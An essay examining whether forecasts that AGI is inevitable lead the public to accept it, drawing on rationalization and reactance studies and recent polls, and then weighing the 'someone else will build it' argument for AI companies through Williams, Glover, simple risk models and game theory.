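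These students let "this will probably happen" influence their answer to "would this be good?", as people often do in arguments about AGI. But the forecasts only softened their opposition to higher fees, since they still preferred cuts to rises at every level of likelihood. If only people with a strong interest in the outcome adjust their wishes to fit forecasts, predictions of AGI may have little effect on the many people who seldom think about it.

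The studies were also small, with about 19 people for each combination of political group and election forecast, and about 17 for each version of the tuition statement. The stated odds only partly changed what students believed. When Kay and colleagues gave the statements to 183 other students, raising the stated chance from 20% to 80% raised their average rating of how likely the change was from 4.26 to 6.00 on a nine-point scale.

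Neither study appears to have had a direct replication. Kay and colleagues drew partly on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which says that people change their attitudes to reduce conflicts among their beliefs and actions. Several laboratories recently repeated a classic experiment on that theory, and *When replication fails* (Sleegers, 2024) describes this as the largest such attempt. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that people's attitudes changed whether or not they had acted by choice, which contradicts the experiment's main prediction. This was a different experiment, so it doesn't refute the studies of elections and tuition, but it is a reason to be cautious about small, older studies based on the same theory.

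### "Certain" and "very likely"

People may react differently to an outcome that is certain than to one that is only likely. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons told 76 undergraduates that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. Some also read that the government would definitely lower the limits, while others read that it would do so if a majority of officials voted for the change, as they probably would. Compared with students who read only about the experts, those told the change was certain liked it more, and those told it was likely tended to like it less. Both effects came from students who drove often.

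Laurin and colleagues then told 258 Americans about a plan to ban phone use while driving. Those who thought an American ban was certain attached less importance to using their phones in the car, while those who thought it was very likely or somewhat likely attached more, as though defending a freedom they might still keep. A ban in India produced neither reaction.

If people respond to AGI in the same way, they will become more accepting of it when told that nobody can stop it, and more opposed when told that it will probably come. A forecaster who puts the chance of AGI at 80% would then cause less resignation than a journalist who reports the forecast as "a matter of when, not if".

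But this is hard to reconcile with the tuition study, in which students were more accepting of a large rise when it was 80% likely than when it was 20% likely, though neither figure made it certain. Perhaps people resist mainly when someone threatens to forbid them something, as a speed limit does but a tuition rise or an election result does not. People might lose their jobs because of AGI, but its arrival would not forbid them anything. A halt would forbid companies and researchers to do certain work, so the speed-limit study may be more relevant to how they would react to a proposed halt.

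Laurin and colleagues also suspect that people would refuse to accept some changes, such as a government decision to arrange everyone's marriage, even if those changes were certain to happen. People who expect AGI to kill them may well refuse to accept it too.

### Before and after a change takes effect

Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, studied whether people's attitudes change when something they have been expecting becomes real. One case was San Francisco's 2014 ban on the sale of plastic water bottles. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, Laurin surveyed 29 residents the day before the ban and 50 others the following week, and the later group viewed it more favourably.

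The next study followed 248 smokers in Ontario, which was about to ban smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. The smokers reported their habits twice, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*. Those who gave their second report before the ban gave roughly the same answers as the first time. Those who gave it afterwards claimed to have smoked less in parks and on patios than they had originally reported, perhaps because this made the ban easier to bear.

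Laurin also surveyed 621 Americans before and after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Their attitudes to his presidency improved within three days of his taking office. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, this was true even of people who had preferred another candidate or disliked his performance at the inauguration. Laurin's explanation is that people adjust more once a situation feels real and they feel stuck with it.

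If AGI followed this pattern, predictions might soften opposition a little, but opposition would soften more after companies released AGI. By then it would be too late to prevent AGI, though public opinion could still affect whether governments restricted it. Opponents of AGI therefore have more reason to fear people getting used to each new system than people getting used to forecasts.

*Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* (Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm, 2025) reports similar results from a much larger project, which used survey data from 49,674 people and six experiments with 4,629 participants. People resisted policies such as car bans and vaccine mandates more when governments were planning them than when they were already in force. Granulo and colleagues' explanation is that before a policy begins, people focus more on what they will personally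 lose than on what society will gain. The project uses different methods from Laurin's studies and offers a different explanation, so it isn't a replication, but it makes the general pattern more credible.

The tendency to accept an existing situation helps whichever side gets its way first, so it could also help campaigners for a halt. Opposition to a ban on large training runs might be strongest just before the ban began, then fade as researchers and customers got used to it.

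### Opinions about AI

Many people now use AI every day, which allows a rough check on these ideas. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (Rutgers University, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who feel angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier, and that young adults have become more negative about AI even though they use it. AI also changed a great deal over this period, so people may be reacting to new systems and incidents, but familiarity has clearly not been enough to make AI popular.

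People don't seem to have given up on controlling it either. In the Rutgers poll, 59% wanted strict regulation of AI and 25% wanted minimal regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a poll by the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, found that two-thirds of adults thought advanced AI would probably cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards.

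Many of these people may also expect AI to keep advancing quickly. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. If that figure and the Rutgers figure of 59% both describe the whole public, between 10% and 51% of Americans find AI's progress faster than they expected and want strict regulation. A poll would have to ask the same people both questions to narrow that range. To learn whether people expect AGI and oppose it, pollsters would also have to ask about AGI specifically.

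People can support regulating AI without rejecting it altogether. University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers (2026) asked Americans whether they agreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its possible benefits, and 49.5% disagreed.

Short messages can change how much regulation people want. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative information about AI's effects on the environment. The positive information lowered support for regulating AI and increased support for subsidising companies that adopt it. But this information concerned whether AI is good, and no published experiment seems to have tested the effect of calling AI inevitable. Survey researchers have also tended to study other influences on opinion. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which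 uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, tries to explain support for slowing AI or banning some kinds of it by people's trust in institutions and their sense of the risks, not by whether they think AI can be stopped.

Warnings may also persuade people less than events do. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups in which the research firm Engagious tested messages about AI. The first groups heard references to Musk, Altman and Amodei, and many people dismissed the future dangers as fearmongering. Later groups heard about a recent AI incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took the dangers much more seriously. This is weak evidence, because focus groups are small and the firm was looking for persuasive messages. But it suggests that some people neither resign themselves to the future that executives predict nor oppose it, because they don't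 believe the predictions.

Researchers could test the effect of inevitability claims by randomly assigning people to read that AGI will probably come, that it will come whatever anyone does, or that it will come unless governments stop it. They should measure approval and resignation separately, because someone may hate the idea of AGI and still do nothing if opposing it seems hopeless. Asking only whether AGI is desirable would miss this. Researchers could also ask participants whether they think a halt would work, and then give them a chance to write to a legislator or donate to a campaign.

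Until someone runs such an experiment, the claim that predictions of AGI make the public accept it is plausible but unproven. The studies of elections and tuition support it, but the study of speed limits suggests that predictions could strengthen opposition if they leave room for doubt. Whether officials see AGI as inevitable may matter more than whether the public does, because fairly few officials would decide whether to impose a halt. Senator Blumenthal, an influential legislator, said he didn't think a pause would happen, but his remark doesn't show whether other people's predictions had persuaded him.

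## Whether AGI's being unstoppable would justify building it

Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Elon Musk in a May 2015 email that he was almost sure nobody could prevent AGI, and gave this as a reason for someone other than Google to build it first. The email, reprinted in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". Altman thought he could recruit many of the top 50 or so people in the field. A nonprofit would ensure that the technology belonged to the world, the staff would earn start-up-style rewards if the project worked, and the project would obey and strongly support all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

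In May 2026, a jury rejected Musk's claims in the lawsuit against OpenAI that had brought the email to light, but it did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

Altman needed three more beliefs to get from "nobody can stop AI" to "someone other than Google should build it first": that Google would otherwise win, that another winner would be better, and that a second project wouldn't make the race more dangerous. He gave no reasons for these beliefs in the email.

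Anthropic gives a fuller version of this reasoning in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character the company wants its AI models to have. The constitution calls Anthropic's strategy a "calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than developers who care less about safety, but it doesn't assert outright that powerful AI is coming regardless. It also says that a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and accepts that many good and reasonable people disagree with Anthropic's strategy.

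Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why the company wanted to work on the most advanced models. The worst dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how those methods change as models grow, and testing large models is probably the only way to prove that they are dangerous. These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to such models, but a government could require other companies to provide that access. Anthropic answers that research isn't enough, because someone also has to build the results into products quickly.

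### The replaceability argument

Altman and Anthropic both rely on the replaceability argument, which has five premises when written out in full:

| Premise | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI will come whatever we do | Empirical | A halt that we could help to bring about |
| 2. Our taking part changes who builds it or how | Empirical | Rivals who would build much the same system anyway |
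| 3. That change is for the better | Empirical, though what counts as better is a moral question | Evidence that we are no safer than the builder we replace |
| 4. Our taking part does not speed the race or raise the danger | Empirical | Rivals who hurry because we joined |
| 5. No duty forbids us to take part | Moral | A duty not to expose people to grave risks without their consent, for example |

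If all five are true, we are permitted to take part. To show that we ought to, we would also need to show that we have a duty to improve the outcome and no better way to do so.

The claim that AGI is unstoppable supplies only the first premise, and a strong version of it undermines the second, that it matters who builds AGI. Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, say that humanity will develop the same technologies "in roughly the same way" whatever we choose. If so, a careful company has no special reason to build AGI itself, because it makes little difference who does. The argument works best for someone who thinks that AGI will arrive regardless but that its developers can still affect what it is like.

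The fourth premise asks for more than the argument needs, since a large benefit could outweigh a small increase in danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that AGI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if a careless company builds it first and a 20% chance if a careful one does. If the careful company joins the race and has a one-in-four chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 30% to 27.5%. But if its arrival makes everyone hurry, and this adds three percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the overall risk is 30.5%, and the company should have stayed out. In general, joining reduces the risk only if:

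q × d > s

q is the careful company's chance of winning, d is how much safer it is than its rival, and s is the extra risk created by its joining. The company's greater safety helps only if it wins, but the extra risk exists whoever wins. A company that persuades its rivals to be more careful reduces s and could make it negative. Askell and colleagues expect commercial success to give Anthropic this kind of influence over policy and industry norms. But in mid-2026, Amodei wrote that the policies Anthropic and other safety advocates had mostly asked for "are not enough", though they had felt like all that was possible.

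Founders can also misjudge how safe their own company will be. In September 2017 two of OpenAI's founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk and Altman about a plan for a new company. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create an "AGI dictatorship", but warned that the plan could give Musk absolute control of AGI. They also told Altman that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement. Less than two years after OpenAI began, some of those who had founded it as a better alternative to Google were worried about who would control it. In the company's favour, they raised the problem in time to do something about it.

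It is harder to judge whether these companies sped up the race. Drago believes that people's choices, including the donations that started OpenAI and the release of ChatGPT, have brought general intelligence decades closer. He doesn't estimate what Google would have done without OpenAI, so "decades" is little more than a guess. But if he is even partly right, OpenAI hastened the technology that Altman didn't want Google to control.

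In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it must make every effort to keep safety research from accelerating the deployment of dangerous technology. It generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, and after training the first version of Claude in spring 2022 it prioritized safety research over a public release. A company that only keeps up with its rivals can follow such a policy without falling far behind, but a company in the lead sets the pace for the others. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 makes the fourth premise harder to defend for Anthropic now than in 2023. Some critics think that a safety-focused company should close if it can't survive without advancing the frontier, because a calmer race would be worth more than its safety research. Nobody has measured q, d or s well enough to settle this.

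### George and the keener chemist

Even if the first four premises are true, taking part could still be wrong. In *Utilitarianism for and against*, Bernard Williams (1973) describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and can't find work, and the strain of supporting the family on his wife's job is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George refuses because he opposes them. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a chemist with no scruples, who would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

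Utilitarianism is the view that people should do whatever produces the most happiness overall. Williams says that, on this view, George should obviously take the job, but he thinks this answer is wrong. Utilitarianism makes George as responsible for what the keener chemist would do as for what he does himself, whereas many people think that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. George's opposition to these weapons may also be one of the commitments he has built his life around. Williams finds it absurd to demand that George set it aside because another man's plans have changed which choice would produce the most happiness, and he calls this demand an attack on George's integrity.

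Williams doesn't think people should always refuse to take part in something terrible. In his other example, a captain is about to have twenty people shot but offers to free nineteen of them if Jim, a visiting botanist, kills one. Williams thinks Jim should probably accept, though he doesn't find this obvious. If Jim refuses, the killings are still the captain's doing. Williams writes that a captain who told Jim "you leave me with no alternative" would be lying, "like most who use that phrase". The remark also applies to a government that says its rivals leave it no choice but to race for AGI.

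George's taking the job is in one way easier to justify than founding an AI company. The job already exists, and the research would go more slowly if he took it, whereas Altman was proposing a new project. A utilitarian could approve of George joining the weapons laboratory and still object to his opening a second one to beat the first.

The appeal to integrity also applies only to people who object to the work. An engineer who thinks building AGI is wrong, but joins a company because someone worse would otherwise take the job, is in George's position. A founder who has always wanted to build AGI gives up no commitment by doing so, so any objection to the founder's choice has to be based on the interests or rights of other people.

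A company might reply that its position is more like Jim's because so many lives are at stake. But the people Jim could save are begging him to accept, and he knows what will happen if he does. The public has made no such request of AI companies, and the companies don't know whether taking part will save anyone.

People who reject utilitarianism can still accept some attempts to make AGI safer from the inside. If a bus is out of control, a passenger may grab the wheel even though the bus will still be dangerous. Amodei appeals to this idea when he says that people can steer the bus but not stop it. The comparison is weaker if people can gain influence over AGI only by helping to build it faster.

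### When "someone else will do it" is true

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the same excuse in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He points out that if the excuse were good, it would justify almost anything, even working as a hired killer, since someone else could always be found to do the job. But Glover judges actions by their consequences, so he can't reject the excuse for that reason alone. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), he accepts that an action that makes no difference isn't wrong. His main reply is that such actions are rarer than people think.

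Glover considers the side effects of a scientist's decision about whether to take a job in weapons research. A scientist who refuses could do something useful instead, whereas the rival who gets the job probably wouldn't have chosen other work for its social value. Taking the job makes the research a little more respectable among colleagues, and refusing on principle does a little to discredit it. A scientist who refuses can also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Some might take the job and secretly work as slowly as possible, but Glover doubts that people can keep up such a lie for years without it affecting the rest of their lives.

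He admits that side effects won't always settle the matter. A scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job. Williams made a similar point about George, who is too obscure for his example to influence many people. But the head of a leading AI company is well known, and when people who warn that AGI could kill everyone build it anyway, others may reasonably wonder whether they mean the warning.

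Glover also distinguishes "someone else will do it" from "my part is too small to matter". He imagines 100 bandits who each steal a different villager's lunch of 100 beans. Their consciences trouble them, so the next week each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No bandit now noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers still have no lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager.

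The same reasoning applies to engineers. If 5,000 of them together bring AGI forward by a year, each brings it forward by an average of about an hour and three-quarters. However small that seems, it is a real contribution unless an equally good engineer would have done the same work, which is doubtful when companies offer fortunes for a single researcher.

Glover doesn't think that asking "What if everyone did that?" answers the replaceability argument. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he notes that a full description of the action has to include the fact that someone else would take the job. The question then becomes what would happen if everyone accepted such jobs when a replacement was waiting, and the answer is the same as it was for one person. Versions of the test that leave out what others will do can lead to disastrous choices. A country following one might disarm because the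 world would be better if every country did, even if its armed rivals would then destroy it. So even if it would be better for every company to stop, it doesn't follow that one company should stop alone.

### When each builder points to the others

The argument becomes circular when several builders make it about one another. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that a DeepMind win would be really bad news, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*. Altman pointed to Google, Anthropic points to developers who care less about safety, and the US Treasury Secretary points to China.

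Suppose that two companies would both prefer that nobody built AGI. With invented values, each scores the outcomes as 3 if both hold back, 2 if it builds AGI alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival builds AGI. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, then:

Value of holding back = 3p

Value of building = 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p

Each company does better by holding back if the other will probably hold back too. If each expects the other to build, both build, and if each expects the other to hold back, both hold back. Their expectations prove correct in either case. In the first case, AGI is coming regardless of what either company does alone, but only because each believes that the other will build it.

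Neither company can escape this just by changing its own mind. But either could offer to stop if the other did and let inspectors check. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it expected to do so if the other leading developers also stopped. A company that justifies its work by pointing to its rivals has a particular duty to find out whether they would accept such an offer. The offer may fail if a rival would rather win than have nobody build AGI. In the example, that rival would score building AGI alone above 3, and the companies would then be in a prisoner's dilemma.

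Glover describes a related effect he calls a spiral. As fewer people buy a currency, others lose confidence in it and stop buying too. Similarly, each new AI company gives the others another rival to cite, and each credible offer to stop makes it a little easier for the next company to offer the same.

The circle also weakens the third premise, because two companies can't each be safer than the other. A careless company can repeat a careful company's argument word for word and may sincerely believe it. Glover worried that if people accepted wrong-seeming acts whenever those acts made no difference, they would use this to excuse terrible behaviour. He considered whether it might be better to keep the idea secret, but it is already well known in AI.

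### What "ought implies can" supports

Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", a principle usually credited to Immanuel Kant. It means that people have a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. If O stands for "someone ought to", C for "someone can" and ¬ for "not", then for any person or group:

O(prevent AGI) ⊃ C(prevent AGI)

so ¬C(prevent AGI) ⊃ ¬O(prevent AGI)

If nobody can prevent AGI, alone or together, then nobody has a duty to prevent it, because it would be unfair to blame people for failing to do the impossible.

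But "ought implies can" doesn't imply that anyone ought to build AGI, or even that anyone may. Suppose looters are certain to empty a shop tonight and nobody can stop them. A passer-by has no duty to save the stock, but that doesn't make it right to join in. Similarly, each company can refrain from building AGI even if it can't prevent others from doing so, so the principle doesn't remove any duty to refrain.

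People may also be able to delay AGI, make it safer or prepare for it, and they could have a duty to do so. Drago argues that people can often choose which technologies to develop first, and sees no reason why tools for cyberattacks should come before tools for defence. Engineers who were certain that AGI was coming could therefore work on defences instead of AGI.

A government's own refusal to sign a treaty doesn't excuse it from trying to stop AGI, because being unwilling is not the same as being unable. People are also seldom certain that they will fail. A lifeguard who thinks there is only a 5% chance of reaching a drowning swimmer may still have a duty to try, unless the attempt is too dangerous. If a halt has a 5% chance of working, governments may likewise have a duty to attempt one, depending on what they would have to give up and what harm a failed attempt would do.

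### The case for hurrying

If AGI is unstoppable, people can still disagree about whether it should come sooner or later. The founders of Mechanize want it sooner because they expect benefits such as medical cures. If they are right about the cures, people would die because of a delay.

About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of roughly 8 billion. Suppose that AGI would end all these deaths as soon as it arrived if it went well, and kill everyone if it went badly. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would save more lives than it cost if, approximately:

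Δr × N > (1 − r) × D

Suppose AGI built now would have a 10% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise prevent all deaths. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay is worth the deaths it would allow if it reduces that chance by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If AGI prevented only half of all deaths at first, the threshold would be below 0.4 points. Anyone who also cares about future generations would accept a delay for a much smaller reduction.

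These figures favour delay only if the risk falls with time. It could fall if safety research made progress, or if governments used the time to agree on inspections. It could rise if careful developers waited while careless ones continued. Anthropic claims that safety researchers need to study advanced models. If that is right, a year's pause could be much more useful after such models exist than before. Even so, Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it might prefer the transition to take centuries rather than years or decades.

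Mechanize's case also depends on who would receive the benefits. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Matthew Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, estimated the chance that human wages would fall below what people need to survive at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Mechanize answers that people could live on investments, charity and government payments, since rich countries already redistribute a lot of income. Drago replies that governments look after people partly because they depend on their work, and that many states that rely on oil money neglect their citizens. Barnett himself wrote that if people lost their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, AGI might well leave them worse off.

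If Drago is right, people would have more power to secure a share of the wealth before full automation than after it. That is a reason to decide how to divide the wealth first, and to accept some delay if deciding takes longer than building AGI. But a delay would help only if governments used the time to decide, and people could die waiting for a cure that AGI would have brought sooner.
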